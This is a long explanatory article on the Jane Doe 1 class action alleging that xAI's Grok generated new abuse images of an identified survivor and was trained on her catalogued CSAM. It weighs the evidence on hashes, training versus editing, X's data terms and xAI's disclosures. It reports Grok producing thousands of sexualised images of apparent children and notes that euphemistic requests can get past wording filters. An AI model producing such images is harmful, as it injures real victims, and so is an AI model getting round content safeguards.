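# The allegation that images of Jane Doe 1's abuse were in Grok's training data

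## What is the Jane Doe 1 lawsuit against xAI?

On 26 August 2026, a survivor of child sexual abuse sued xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, in the US federal court for the Northern District of California. She is suing under the pseudonym Jane Doe 1. She alleges that Grok, xAI's chatbot, generated new abuse images depicting her. Grok can create and edit images, and xAI built it into X, formerly Twitter. She also alleges that images of her abuse were in Grok's training data, the images and text from which the model learned. No court ruling on either allegation has been reported so far.

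Child-protection bodies use the term child sexual abuse material, or CSAM, for images or videos showing the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. Federal statutes use the older term "child pornography", so it still appears in court papers.

### The parties, the class and the remedies

Jane Doe 1 filed the lawsuit in San Jose, according to the Daily Journal's *Survivor says xAI trained Grok on her childhood abuse images* (2026). *Doe v. xAI* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) gives the docket number as 5:26-cv-09016, but that newsletter post carries a ChatGPT byline, so the number is worth checking against the court's docket. Girard Sharp and Marsh Law Firm represent Jane Doe 1, and Sarah London of Girard Sharp and Margaret Mabie of Marsh Law Firm spoke for her in the press release quoted in Gizmodo's *Grok Not Only Generates Child Porn but Was Also Trained On It*.

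SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, and xAI took the name SpaceXAI in July, according to Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026). The name may have changed again since then. Silverman (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* that Oregon's November suit over Grok named SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp. and that a "SpaceXSI" spokesperson replied.

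The suit followed a surge of sexual images made with Grok that began in late December 2025. The plaintiff's lawyers cite the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online platforms, which estimated that Grok produced more than three million sexualised images in the 11 days to 8 January. More than 23,000 of those appeared to show children, according to The Star's *Child abuse victim sues Musk's xAI over AI-generated images*. Musk wrote on 14 January that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors made by Grok. These figures cover Grok's output, so they are not evidence of what xAI put into the training data.

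Jane Doe 1 wants to sue on behalf of other people as well as herself. In a class action, one or a few named plaintiffs represent everyone in a similar position, but only if a judge certifies the class. Until then, the class is only "proposed". Her lawyers estimate that it has thousands of members. CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images, videos* (2026) describes the case as a lawsuit from thousands of victims, which is easy to misread because the thousands are people the class might cover, and most of them may not know the case exists.

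According to Hetzscholdt's paraphrase, the class would include people in the United States whose childhood images or videos Grok altered into child pornography as federal law defines it. If the paraphrase is accurate, membership depends on what Grok produced, and a person could qualify even if no picture of them was in a training dataset. In her public statement, London went further and accused xAI of training its models on the abuse images of every survivor in the class.

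The plaintiff asks for a jury trial, damages and court orders that would stop Grok from producing more such images. She seeks damages under Masha's Law, a federal statute that, according to The Star, lets victims recover at least $150,000 per violation. She also wants xAI to destroy material, but press accounts differ on what the order would cover. Gizmodo and the Daily Journal described an order covering the CSAM that Grok generated, including, in Gizmodo's account, any that xAI could use for training. The Star described an order covering any illegal material the company holds. Only the broader order would clearly cover original abuse images in a dataset.

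Neither xAI nor SpaceX answered reporters' questions about the suit. In other cases the company has blamed users. In late August it sued two users who face criminal charges over images made with Grok, seeking to have them pay the costs of their victims' lawsuits, according to the Irish Examiner's *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk's AI chatbot used photos*. In November its spokesperson told Silverman that the people who tried to make such material had broken the terms of service and worked hard to get around the safeguards, which the company had since tightened.

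### An identified survivor

Unlike most people who appear in abuse images online, Jane Doe 1 has been officially identified. The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit organisation that receives reports of CSAM from internet companies and the public, identified her many years ago. Images of her abuse have circulated for about twenty years, and police forces have sent NCMEC many copies. She is also enrolled in the Child Exploitation Notification Program, through which the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) notifies identified victims when their images turn up. CyberScoop reported that she still receives these notices.

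The plaintiff's lawyers say the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) found AI-generated images on X that depict her. C3P searches the internet for known CSAM and sends removal notices to the companies hosting it.

Her status settles whether the child in the images exists, which is often hard to establish in cases about AI-generated images. Mabie told reporters that in many criminal cases nobody can prove the child is real. She argued that investigators in this case can connect the new images to a documented set of old ones, and so to a living person. That connection helps identify who is depicted, but it doesn't show how Grok came to depict her.

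### Hashes and hash lists

Child-protection bodies use hashes to recognise copies of catalogued images. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and there are two rather different kinds.

The same file always gives the same exact hash, and any change to the file gives an unrelated one. If someone makes a single pixel one shade darker in a photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, no viewer could see the difference, but about 128 bits of a 256-bit hash will change. That is as many as would differ between the hashes of two unrelated photographs. Files with the same exact hash are for all practical purposes identical, but pictures with different hashes may still look the same.

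A perceptual hash depends on how the picture looks. In one simple version, the program shrinks the photograph to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares and calculates their average brightness. It writes a 1 for each square lighter than the average and a 0 for each darker one, producing a 64-bit code. Each square covers 15,625 of the original pixels, so darkening one pixel will almost certainly leave the code unchanged. Saving the photograph again at lower quality might flip 3 of the 64 bits. The software counts the bits that differ between two codes and reports a match if the count is below a threshold.

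Two unrelated photographs would differ in about 32 bits. If the bits behaved like coin tosses, two unrelated codes would differ by 3 bits or fewer about twice in a quadrillion comparisons. Real photographs are less random (many have a bright sky above dark ground), so false matches are more common than this estimate, and it is sensible to have a trained person confirm a match before anyone relies on it. The systems in daily use are more elaborate than this grid, but they also compare codes for closeness.

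A hash list is a database of such codes for known CSAM, meaning material that child-protection bodies have already identified and catalogued. NCMEC keeps one. A company can check every picture that users upload, or every picture in a dataset before training begins, against the list without its staff having to look at the images or keep copies of them. Lieff Cabraser's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), from another suit against xAI, describes hash matching and filtering sexual and abusive content out of training data as standard industry precautions. The plaintiffs offer that description in support of their own claim.

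A hash list can only identify abuse images that someone has already catalogued. A match shows that a copy is present, but not who put it there or when. Investigators cannot run a hash list over a finished model, because a model consists of numerical parameters and holds no picture files to compare. To check training data this way, they need the dataset itself or a reliable record of what was in it.

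### The other Jane Doe 1

Another class action against xAI in the same court also has a lead plaintiff called Jane Doe 1. Three Tennessee teenagers, represented by different lawyers, filed that case, No. 5:26-cv-02246, on 16 March 2026. The two women have no connection beyond the pseudonym.

In the Tennessee case, a man turned ordinary photographs of girls into sexual images and videos. One of the girls had sent him some of the pictures, and he took others from a yearbook and social media. He used neither the Grok chatbot nor X, according to Michigan Public's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026). The plaintiffs say he used an outside app running on xAI's technology. Their lawyers say the files that reached xAI's servers "were not unlawful CSAM" until the company's AI altered them.

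The source pictures in the August case were unlawful from the start, and images of the plaintiff had been on hash lists for years. If recognisable copies passed through xAI's systems, whether in a dataset or as a user's upload, a check against a list could have caught them. Hash matching could not have stopped anyone from uploading a yearbook photograph, because it would not be on a hash list. The lawsuit raises the factual question of whether xAI ran such checks, and on what material.

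The proposed classes in the two lawsuits are much more alike than the facts. The Tennessee lawyers define their class as everyone in the United States whose real childhood images "xAI/Grok" altered into sexualised pictures in which they are identifiable. Going by Hetzscholdt's paraphrase of the August definition, many people would belong to both classes.

An amendment to the Tennessee suit in July 2026 made confusion even more likely. It added two plaintiffs, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, and a new defendant, Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. In a statement about the amendment, Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms acting for the plaintiffs, alleged that Stability AI had trained its models on CSAM. Another class action against xAI, over sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented, does concern Grok's training. Its plaintiffs alleged that xAI skips the standard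 filtering of sexual and abusive content, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit*. That is a weaker claim than alleging that images of a particular person's abuse were in the training data.

### Training a model and editing a picture

Much of the August dispute depends on the difference between training a model on a picture and giving a trained model a picture to edit.

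To train an image model, a developer first gathers a very large collection of pictures, usually with captions. When xAI released its image model Aurora in December 2024, it announced that it had trained the model on billions of examples from the internet. During training, a program typically hides or scrambles part of each picture and has the model predict what is missing. The program measures the error and adjusts the model's parameters very slightly to improve the next prediction. After many rounds, the parameters capture general patterns, such as how light falls on skin, how a face looks from the side, and which words go with which shapes. The developer then stops adjusting the parameters and releases the model. The Tennessee complaint refers to a neural network "storing billions of files", which is misleading because the files stay in the developer's dataset and the model keeps only what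 the adjustments left in its parameters.

Image editing happens after training, when a user gives the finished model a picture and a written instruction. The model turns the picture into numbers and computes a new picture from them, keeping some features and changing others. This doesn't change the model's parameters. The face in the result can come from the user's picture, so the model need not have been trained on images of that person. This kind of editing is enough to explain the Tennessee plaintiffs' account, even if their yearbook photographs were never in xAI's dataset.

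An edited picture can later become training data. Developers often save or log what their systems produce, as the Tennessee lawyers point out, and a company might include those saved pictures in the data for its next model. That would be a separate step from the edit, because someone would have to select the pictures and run the training.

When Grok produces an image of a known survivor, a user may have uploaded the original a moment earlier, or xAI may have trained Grok on copies it collected long before. The plaintiff's main allegation about Grok's output, as quoted by the Irish Examiner, is that Grok generated the images "using real images" of her and other class members, which could equally describe an upload or training.

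The C3P finding leaves the same question open. The lawyers say that C3P identified the new images on X by their fingerprints, meaning hashes. An exact hash could not have identified them, because a newly generated file's hash would not be on any list. A perceptual hash could have if the new image still looked much like a catalogued one, as an edited copy often would.

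## What does the complaint say about the training data, and on what evidence?

Jane Doe 1 makes two allegations about abuse images in Grok's training data. The first is that a dataset xAI used contained known CSAM of her. The second is that xAI trains its models on public X posts and on Grok's own output, so that abusive pictures go back into training. Either allegation could be true without the other. xAI could have collected old copies of her images from the web and never trained on Grok's output, or it could have trained on that output after removing every picture of her.

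The two claims also differ in timing. A model can't learn from a picture made after its training ended. If Grok produced an image of Jane Doe 1 in January 2026, that image could have influenced later models but not the one that made it, so recycled output can't explain the first AI-generated image of her. An older post on X could explain it, if someone had shared the original images there and xAI had then trained a model on them. Both claims would then be true, because the known material would have reached the dataset through public posts.

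### The inclusion claim

News reports describe the claim about Grok's training data differently. The Daily Journal reported an allegation that xAI used CSAM in the data. Gizmodo also reported an allegation that training on images of Jane Doe 1's abuse led Grok to produce more images of her. In the Irish Examiner's account, her lawyers accuse xAI of adding CSAM that depicts her to its datasets "after new images were publicly posted". This wording leaves it unclear whether the lawyers mean copies of the original images that people shared on X or AI-generated pictures that appeared there later.

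The most specific version of the allegation is in a post with a ChatGPT byline in Hetzscholdt's newsletter. The post says that a dataset xAI used contained the survivor's images, which had long been hashed. Because the post is a machine-written summary, its account needs to be checked against the complaint.

Proof that Jane Doe 1's images were in a dataset would support the allegation that they were in Grok's training data, but it would not show that they caused Grok's images of her. A developer may filter a picture out of a dataset before training starts. A picture that stays in may have no visible effect on what the model later produces, since one example among billions usually changes the parameters very little. Even if xAI did train on her images, Grok could still have made a particular picture of her from something a user uploaded.

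Anyone who wanted to test the claim would need details that CyberScoop, Gizmodo and the Irish Examiner do not report:

- Which dataset contained the images. Outsiders can often search a public scraped dataset, but only xAI and people it lets in can search a private one.
- Which Grok model xAI trained on it. The company has released several, and the data for one need not have gone into another.
- Who compared the hashes, and whether they used exact or perceptual ones.
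- When the images entered the dataset, and when the training took place.
- How anyone outside xAI came to see the data.

The complaint is longer than any news story about it and may include some of these details. But the plaintiff could hardly know most of them so early in the case, because xAI has not published Grok's training data. Her lawyers would need a leak, a witness from inside the company, or evidence that xAI used a public dataset.

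The plaintiffs in the amended Tennessee suit can more easily support their allegation that Stability AI trained on CSAM. Lieff Cabraser's statement concerns the company's open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and researchers have found abuse material in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. Judging by the coverage of their case, Jane Doe 1's lawyers have no comparable public finding about a dataset that xAI is known to have used.

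### The reuse claim

Gizmodo described the suit as the first to accuse xAI of training its models on CSAM that the models had produced. To support this claim, the lawyers can cite xAI's published terms. According to Gizmodo, they allege that company policy makes anything posted publicly on X, and anything Grok generates, eligible for training.

Journalists drew much stronger conclusions from that policy in some articles than in others. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* is among the firmest, summarising the complaint as an allegation that the company is already training Grok on such images.

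| Account | Wording | How strong the statement is |
|---|---|---|
| Gizmodo, quoting the complaint | "If such material entered training" | Conditional |
| Gizmodo, describing xAI's policy | "training-eligible content" | xAI may use the material |
| Daily Journal | "potentially creating a cycle" | xAI used Grok's images, and a cycle may follow |
| CyberScoop | "likely ingested by the model" | xAI probably used CSAM posted on X |
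| Gizmodo, describing the result | "automatically fed back into the chatbot" | xAI used every abusive image Grok posted |
| Law360 | "actually recycles those outputs" | xAI is doing it |

Only the first row of the table quotes the complaint directly. The quotation comes from a passage about why deleting individual pictures would not end the harm. The lawyers argue that if abusive material entered training, its influence would probably persist in the model and contribute to further abusive images. The word "if" does not necessarily mean they doubt that it did. Lawyers often argue in the alternative, and according to the Daily Journal's summary, the complaint makes the allegation unconditionally elsewhere. Still, the sentence is what one would expect from lawyers who have read xAI's policy but have not seen its data.

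Gizmodo's two descriptions show a gap in the reasoning. A post is eligible for training because xAI's terms give the company permission to use it, but the terms don show whether it did. That depends on what xAI collected, filtered out and chose for a particular model. CyberScoop's "likely" is more careful, but it also assumes that xAI collects posts more or less wholesale and that its filters miss a good deal of CSAM.

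### The press release and the headlines

The lawyers' public statements are firmer than the passage with the "if". In the press release that Gizmodo quoted, London wrote, without any condition, that xAI must answer for "knowingly training its models on images of the horrific abuse she suffered". London also alleges here that xAI knew about the images, which is harder to prove than their presence in the training data.

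Whether "knowingly" is the right word depends on whether xAI checked its dataset and what it found. If xAI compared the dataset against a hash list, found matches and trained on the pictures anyway, it knew. If it never ran the check, it chose not to find out something it could have learned easily. Many people would consider that nearly as bad, but it is different from knowing about a particular survivor's images. If it ran the check and its software missed altered copies, it may not have known. The Irish Examiner reported an allegation that xAI ignored industry-standard methods of safeguarding against abuse material. That sounds most like never running the check, although the newspaper did not specify whether the complaint means checks on training data or on what users see.

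In the same release, Mabie says that possessing, producing and distributing CSAM are all crimes and that "xAI did all three". This accusation is broader than London's and could be true even if xAI never trained on an abuse image. A company could produce CSAM when its model generates an image, distribute it when the image appears on its platform, and possess it while the file is on its servers. Because the statement appears alongside London's, a reader could easily take it as further support for the training allegation.

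Most headlines attributed the allegation properly. Law360 and the Daily Journal both wrote that the survivor "says" xAI trained Grok on abuse images, and Gizmodo's headline ends with "New Lawsuit Claims". But the headlines omit that the training allegation has two parts and that the published evidence for them differs. The Agence France-Presse report that Citizen Digital carried opens more cautiously, saying xAI is accused of using decades-old images of a victim to generate new abusive material, which need not mean that it trained Grok on them.

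### Hash lists and public discoveries

The presence of images of Jane Doe 1's abuse on hash lists is probably the least disputable part of her evidence. The images have circulated so widely and for so long that a very large collection gathered from the web could plausibly include some copies, but this doesn't prove that one does. Many catalogued images presumably circulate in places that web scrapers never reach, and a hash list doesn't record which companies hold copies.

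The complaint, as quoted by CyberScoop, also states that "CSAM depicting Plaintiff has been found on xAI" through investigative reporting, takedown requests and criminal cases. The phrase "on xAI" is unclear because xAI is a company. The lawyers could mean posts on X, pictures in the Grok app or files on the company's servers, and the images could be original or AI-generated. The same passage then alleges that Grok generated images of her, so the lawyers may mean both kinds.

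None of the routes the lawyers list would normally let anyone see training data. Reporters can look at public posts and at what Grok returns to them. Organisations that send takedown requests search publicly available material, so a request is evidence that a picture was on the platform at the time. The picture may also stay there after the request. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) described two state lawsuits that cite the Center for Countering Digital Hate's study of Grok images on X. Almost 30% of the images of children that the researchers identified were still available at least a week after they flagged them, and many stayed accessible at separate addresses after removal. A longer time online gives xAI more chances to collect a picture, but it doesn't show that the company did.

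Investigators could learn more from criminal cases. A conviction may establish, beyond reasonable doubt, that a particular person used Grok to make an illegal image, and the case file may include the person's prompts and any images they uploaded. If those records showed that a user gave Grok one of the original images of Jane Doe 1, the upload would explain the result. The claim that her images were in the training data would be much stronger if the records showed that Grok produced a close copy of a catalogued image from a written request alone. The published accounts report no such details about the cases the complaint refers to.

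There have been many investigations. Gizmodo reported that xAI, in its suit against two users, claimed to have helped in the arrest of at least 244 people who created or distributed child sexual abuse material through Grok. Silverman reported that Oregon's complaint cites more than 135,000 reports that xAI has sent since 2025 to the CyberTipline, NCMEC's channel for reports of suspected child exploitation. Combined monthly reports from xAI and X Corp. rose nearly 90%, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026.

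These numbers are poor evidence about training, in either direction, because they count suspicions that arose while people were using the services. They also reveal little about individual cases, because fewer than 13,500 of xAI's reports, less than one in ten, initially gave investigators enough information to act on. A rise in reporting can mean more abuse, better detection or both. At most, the figures show that the two companies had some means of recognising suspected material when people used their services. xAI's engineers would have to say whether it applied anything similar to its datasets.

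In the complaint, the lawyers also argue from what Grok can do. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, they describe xAI's safeguards as a filter on the wording of requests. They write that indirect or euphemistic requests can get past such a filter, so a model that can still generate sexual or abusive content will inevitably generate some CSAM. The plaintiffs in the earlier class action over sexual deepfakes made a related argument about the training data. They alleged, Bloomberg Government reported, that Grok could not have made the deepfakes if xAI had filtered sexual and abusive content out of that data. Their lead plaintiff had posted a photograph of herself fully clothed, and Grok turned it into a bikini picture. Even if their reasoning is correct, it only suggests that the data included sexual content of some kind. Training on lawful pictures of adults might be enough to give a model the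 abilities that the lawyers describe, so the argument can't establish that anyone's abuse images were in the data.

### What the hash matches could mean

Reports differ most about the hashes. According to CyberScoop, the suit alleges that Jane Doe 1's material has "well known hash-values" that have shown up in deepfakes made with Grok and spread on X. The Irish Examiner reports that C3P used the images' fingerprints to identify AI-generated CSAM of her on X. According to Hetzscholdt's summary, Jane Doe 1's hashed images were in a dataset. Nobody could find a match there without access to the data.

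CyberScoop's version can't be literally true of exact hashes. If a file on X has the same exact hash as a listed original, it is a perfect copy that Grok did not make, so the match would be evidence that someone posted known CSAM on X. Such matches are less common than they might seem, because social media platforms usually compress uploaded pictures, which changes the hash.

An exact hash can identify an AI-generated picture only after analysts have recognised the picture as CSAM by other means and a child-protection body has added its hash to a list. Later copies of the picture will then match.

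Whether a perceptual hash could have done that depends on how much of the old picture the edit left in place. If a user has Grok repaint a quarter of a catalogued picture, the edit affects 16 of the 64 squares in the simple 64-bit code made from an 8 by 8 grid. If the overall average hardly moves, and each repainted square is as likely to become a 1 as a 0, about 8 of the 64 bits will change. Software that accepts a difference of up to 3 bits would catch only about 1 in 100 such edits, while software that accepts up to 10 would catch about 9 in 10.

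The looser threshold produces more false matches. If the bits behaved like coin tosses, two unrelated codes would differ by 10 bits or fewer about once in 100 million comparisons. Checking a million posts against a million listed codes takes a trillion comparisons, which would produce about 10,000 false matches. With the 3-bit threshold, the expected number is close to zero. Real systems face the same trade-off. To judge C3P's finding, a court would want to know the type of hash, the threshold and whether an analyst confirmed the result.

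A perceptual hash of this kind doesn't identify people, either. If Grok depicted a known person in an entirely new composition, the image's hash would be no closer to the listed hashes than an unrelated picture's would be. So if C3P's software did find the AI-generated images this way, those images must have kept much of the layout of catalogued ones. That would be good evidence that an original image was used to make them. The original could have been a file a user uploaded or, less commonly, a training image that the model had memorised and reproduced nearly unchanged.

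Software may also have played a smaller part than the word "fingerprints" suggests. An analyst who knows the original images might recognise the survivor by eye, or find an AI-generated picture because someone posted it next to a catalogued one. Mabie's account that investigators can associate the new images with the old ones is equally consistent with human identification and a software match. Neither adds much evidence that the original images were in the training data, beyond the fact that Grok made the picture.

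CyberScoop and the Irish Examiner describe matches among images on X, but neither reports that anyone has compared the hashes with xAI's data. A match in xAI's dataset would be far more important, because an exact hash match with NCMEC's list would make it almost certain that xAI had held a copy of a catalogued image. The remaining question would be whether the company trained a model on it.

### xAI's public responses

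xAI and SpaceX have said a good deal about abusive images and, in the statements reported so far, nothing about whether such images were in Grok's training data. They did not answer reporters who asked about this suit. A company facing a lawsuit often declines to comment, so its silence is not evidence for the allegation.

Musk's "Literally zero" post of 14 January, seven months before Jane Doe 1 sued, was about what he knew of the pictures Grok had produced. He also implied that users were mainly responsible, CyberScoop reported, and claimed that Grok "will refuse to produce anything illegal". On the same day, X's Safety account announced measures to stop the Grok account on X from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and added that X removes CSAM. These assurances concern what Grok makes and what X hosts, so whether they were true does not show whether xAI's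 dataset contained abuse images.

By the summer, xAI was itself arguing in court that people had used Grok to make such images. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company had sued a South Carolina man over CSAM he allegedly generated with Grok, while facing other suits that blamed xAI instead. The late-August suit against two users took the same approach. xAI can seek to hold users responsible for what Grok produced without explaining what it trained Grok on.

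The company gave its fullest statement on 23 November, when Oregon and Virginia sued. Its spokesperson called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and acknowledged that some people had found ways to misuse Grok Imagine, its image generator, earlier in the year. The spokesperson told Silverman that classifiers, programs that sort material into categories such as allowed and forbidden, screen every request before Grok makes an image and check every image afterwards. This partly answers the complaint's criticism of filters that check only wording, since checking the finished image doesn't depend on how the user phrased the request.

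The company's statement doesn't answer the allegation about training. Classifiers like these run alongside a finished model. They may stop it from showing a user a forbidden picture, but they don't remove anything from the dataset or undo what the model has learned, so the quality of a company's filters doesn't show whether it trained the model on CSAM. The statement was also a response to the two states, whose lawsuits didn't raise the training allegation, at least as the press described them. Oregon's list of missing protections, in Silverman's report, covers testing before release, filters on requests and outputs, independent evaluations and monitoring for new ways around the rules. The Record's account of the Virginia suit focuses on "spicy mode", weak safeguards and misleading assurances to consumers. A state can win a consumer-protection case on those grounds without finding out what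 was in a dataset, so the absence of the training allegation from the coverage is only weak evidence against Jane Doe 1's claim.

xAI should eventually have to reply more directly in her own case. The August news stories appeared within days of the filing, too early for xAI to have responded in court. Unless a judge dismisses the suit first or the parties settle, federal rules require the company to admit each allegation, deny it, or say it lacks the information to do either. xAI could more plausibly claim to lack information about what a stranger uploaded to Grok years ago and later deleted than about its own training data.

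## Could public posts on X and Grok's own images have carried abuse material into training?

Abuse material could have reached xAI's training data through public posts and Grok's own pictures, and the companies' terms allowed them to train on both. In a summary published under EU law in July 2026, xAI disclosed that it had trained one Grok model on images from social media, but that model produces text. xAI has disclosed very little about the data used to train the models that make Grok's pictures, and no public document traces an abusive image from a post into training.

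For one abusive picture to affect the pictures Grok makes later, every step in this table has to happen.

| Step | What is documented | What is assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone posts an abusive image, or Grok generates one | Grok posted thousands of sexualised images of apparent children | How many were CSAM |
| X or xAI stores it | Both keep content for some time | That the file was still there when xAI collected data |
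| The terms allow training on it | They do, unless the account holder opts out | Very little |
| No filter removes it | xAI reports screening for illegal content | How much the screening misses |
| xAI selects it for an image model | xAI trained a text-producing model on images from X | That it did the same for an image generator |
| It affects that model | Nothing public | That the effect is large enough to matter |

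### Abusive pictures on X

The best estimate of how much material was available comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's study of the surge in sexual images. The Center randomly sampled 20,000 of about 4.62 million image posts that Grok made on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. It estimated that Grok had posted 23,338 photorealistic sexualised images of people who appeared to be children (95% interval roughly 17,099 to 30,039). These details come from the ChatGPT-written post in Hetzscholdt's newsletter, so they need checking against the study itself.

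The arithmetic is consistent. Dividing 23,338 by 4.62 million gives about 0.5%, which corresponds to roughly 101 images in the sample, each representing 231 posts. Sampling error alone would give an interval of about 81 to 121 images, or 18,800 to 27,900 posts. The reported interval is wider, equivalent to 74 to 130 images, perhaps because the researchers also allowed for mistakes in classifying images.

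Even at the low end, Grok was posting more than 1,500 such images a day. But this isn't a count of CSAM, because a picture of a child in a bikini or underwear can be sexualised without showing the sexually explicit conduct that the federal definition of child pornography requires. The researchers also had to judge age from appearance, so some of the people they took for children may have been adults. An unknown share of the 23,338 images would be unlawful, and the estimate doesn't show whether any of them depicted Jane Doe 1.

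In other respects the figure is too low for the purpose, because it leaves out original CSAM that users posted themselves and whatever people made in the Grok app but never shared on X. *Grok Unleashed* (2026), by the European research group AI Forensics, examined about two thousand user conversations with Grok. Most of the content showed nudity or sexual activity, and the researchers reported some of it to French regulators because they suspected that the people depicted were minors. The paper also cited reporting that the app's images and videos were far more explicit than the pictures the Grok account posted on X. The findings can't be scaled up to all of Grok's users, but they show that public posts were only part of the problem.

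### Storage, permission and opt-outs

A public post normally stays on X until its author or the company removes it. xAI also keeps conversations with Grok by default. In consumer FAQs dated 12 May, xAI (2025) told users that conversations they deleted would leave its systems within 30 days, unless the company had separated them from the account or needed to keep them for safety, security or legal reasons. xAI can keep a file as evidence for the police without adding it to a training dataset, and deleting a post does not remove a copy that is already in one.

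X's permission to train on public posts is broad and predates the surge. Switzerland's data protection regulator, the FDPIC, found that X used people's public posts to train Grok by default and had offered an opt-out since 16 July 2024. X's explanation was changing at about that time. The technology site Thurrott reported that month that X's support page still described Grok as not "pre-trained on X data", while X was already using public posts for later training and fine-tuning.

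xAI's FAQs of May 2025 state that the company may train on prompts and other material that people submit through the Grok app or website, "along with Grok's responses". That would cover both uploaded photographs and generated pictures. In the version of its *Terms of Service* (2025) that took effect on 14 February, xAI claimed an irrevocable right to use people's inputs and outputs to improve its products. The same terms banned the sexualisation or exploitation of children, but the clause granting rights over content has no exception for content that breaks the rules.

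CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* compared X's own terms of November 2024 with those that took effect on 15 January 2026, and found that only the newer terms expressly counted prompts and outputs as users' content. The change probably made little practical difference, because the support page had covered interactions with Grok since 2024. By October 2026, X's licence extended to anything users "create, generate, post, or display" and included "training of our machine learning and artificial intelligence models", according to the copy in *Content License Including AI Training* by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms.

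The help page X was using in June 2026 is the most specific. It says X "may share with xAI your public X data", along with users' inputs to Grok and the results, to train Grok and other generative models. The public data includes posts, profiles and figures such as repost counts.

The exclusions are real but leave a good deal in:

- X users can turn off training in their privacy settings or make their accounts private. App and website users have a similar setting.
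- xAI excludes conversations in Private Chat, a mode that doesn't save them, and content from business customers.
- Anyone who rates an answer may be giving xAI that conversation for training, even after opting out.
- In some regions outside the EU and the UK, people who use Grok without logging in can't opt out.

Only the account holder can make these choices. If a stranger posts a survivor's picture, she has no setting to change, and someone who trades in abuse images has little reason to change theirs for her. xAI's 2026 privacy policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Publicly available data used for model training*, also lets the company train on publicly available information from the internet, so a copy on another website could reach the dataset through xAI's web crawler.

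The complaint is right that public posts and Grok's output are eligible for training, but that doesn't mean they were used. A licence from a user also can't make CSAM lawful to possess.

### What the filters are known to do

The complaint states that xAI says it excludes violent content from training data but doesn't mention CSAM. This is an accurate reading of the May 2025 FAQs, where xAI wrote that it removes information it doesn't want its models to learn from, "such as violent content". But violent content is given as an example, and a company could remove CSAM without listing it in an FAQ. The passage also deals mainly with web pages and text, from which Grok learned language.

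The omission looks less significant given xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which the EU requires. In it, xAI reports using "filtering, keyword-based rules and model-based classifiers" to avoid or remove content that may be illegal, a category that must include CSAM.

A keyword rule checks the words that come with a picture, so an abuse image with an innocent caption would pass. A classifier analyzes the picture itself, so it can catch images nobody has seen before, but it will miss some. Hash matching is the check best suited to catalogued images like Jane Doe 1's. xAI doesn't mention it, but "filtering" could include it, so it's unclear whether the company used it.

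X would have removed some pictures before xAI collected any. In its *California Terms of Service Report* for the second half of 2024, X said it used image-processing models and other machine learning methods to find posts that break its rules. But many Grok images were still online a week after researchers flagged them, which suggests that the system was far from complete.

Business Insider reported in September 2025 that it had spoken to more than 30 people who work or used to work on xAI's data. Twelve of them said they had encountered sexually explicit material, including users' requests for AI-generated CSAM. The workers said xAI told them to flag any CSAM so that the company could quarantine it and keep it out of training.

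The workers' accounts are the closest thing to an inside view of the process. If abusive requests and pictures reached workers' screens, earlier automatic checks had let some through, and material from real users was reaching the people who prepare and review data for Grok. But workers who flag pictures add another filter, and the accounts describe an instruction to keep CSAM out. They don't establish that any of it ended up in a dataset.

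Human review can cover only a small part of a very large image collection, so most of the images get only automatic checks. A worker who looked at one picture a second for 2,000 hours a year would need about 139 years to view a billion.

### The data behind Grok's image models

Grok first generated images in August 2024, using FLUX.1, a model made by the German company Black Forest Labs. xAI didn't train FLUX.1, so its use of X posts can't explain what that model produced. In December 2024, xAI replaced FLUX.1 with its own model, Aurora. xAI says it trained Aurora on billions of examples from the internet, but doesn't say whether they included material from X.

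Grok Imagine, which makes images and short videos, followed in 2025. According to eWeek's *xAI Launches Grok Imagine 1.0 Video Generator Amid Ongoing Safety Controversies*, xAI released version 1.0 in early 2026, after the surge. Digital Today reported that xAI released a preview of Grok Imagine Video 1.5 in June.

At the time of the surge, outsiders had little information about xAI's training data. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models grades AI companies on how much they disclose. Its December 2025 *xAI Transparency Report* gave the company zero on every question about the source, size and processing of its training data. The center's example of an adequate answer on processing methods includes removing CSAM, and it gives checking hashes against NCMEC's database as an example of a technique.

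xAI has disclosed more since then, but about a different sort of model. The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content they used to train a general-purpose model, and Grok 4.5 was the first for which xAI did so. The July version places the model in the highest size band, with more than a billion images, and lists social media images among the sources. In the August version, which also covers the update to Grok 4.6, the company specifies images from X.

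It also answers "yes" when asked whether it trained the model on data from users' interactions, and ticks images as one of the types. This is stronger evidence than a clause in the terms, because xAI has confirmed that pictures from X and from its users went into a Grok model.

It is less clear whether Grok's own images entered training. xAI reports training on synthetic (AI-generated) images, but describes them as data it creates on purpose, for example where other material is scarce. That description doesn't cover a picture Grok made for an X user. Such a picture could have entered as user data or as an ordinary X post, but the summary doesn't break down either category in enough detail to tell.

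xAI describes Grok 4.5's training collection as designed for a "text-output model with strong multimodal understanding", so the model learned from pictures to interpret them. If those pictures included CSAM, xAI trained a model on CSAM, which would be a major finding for Jane Doe 1's lawyers. But it wouldn't explain the images Grok generates unless xAI also used the same pictures, or what Grok 4.5 had learned from them, to build an image generator.

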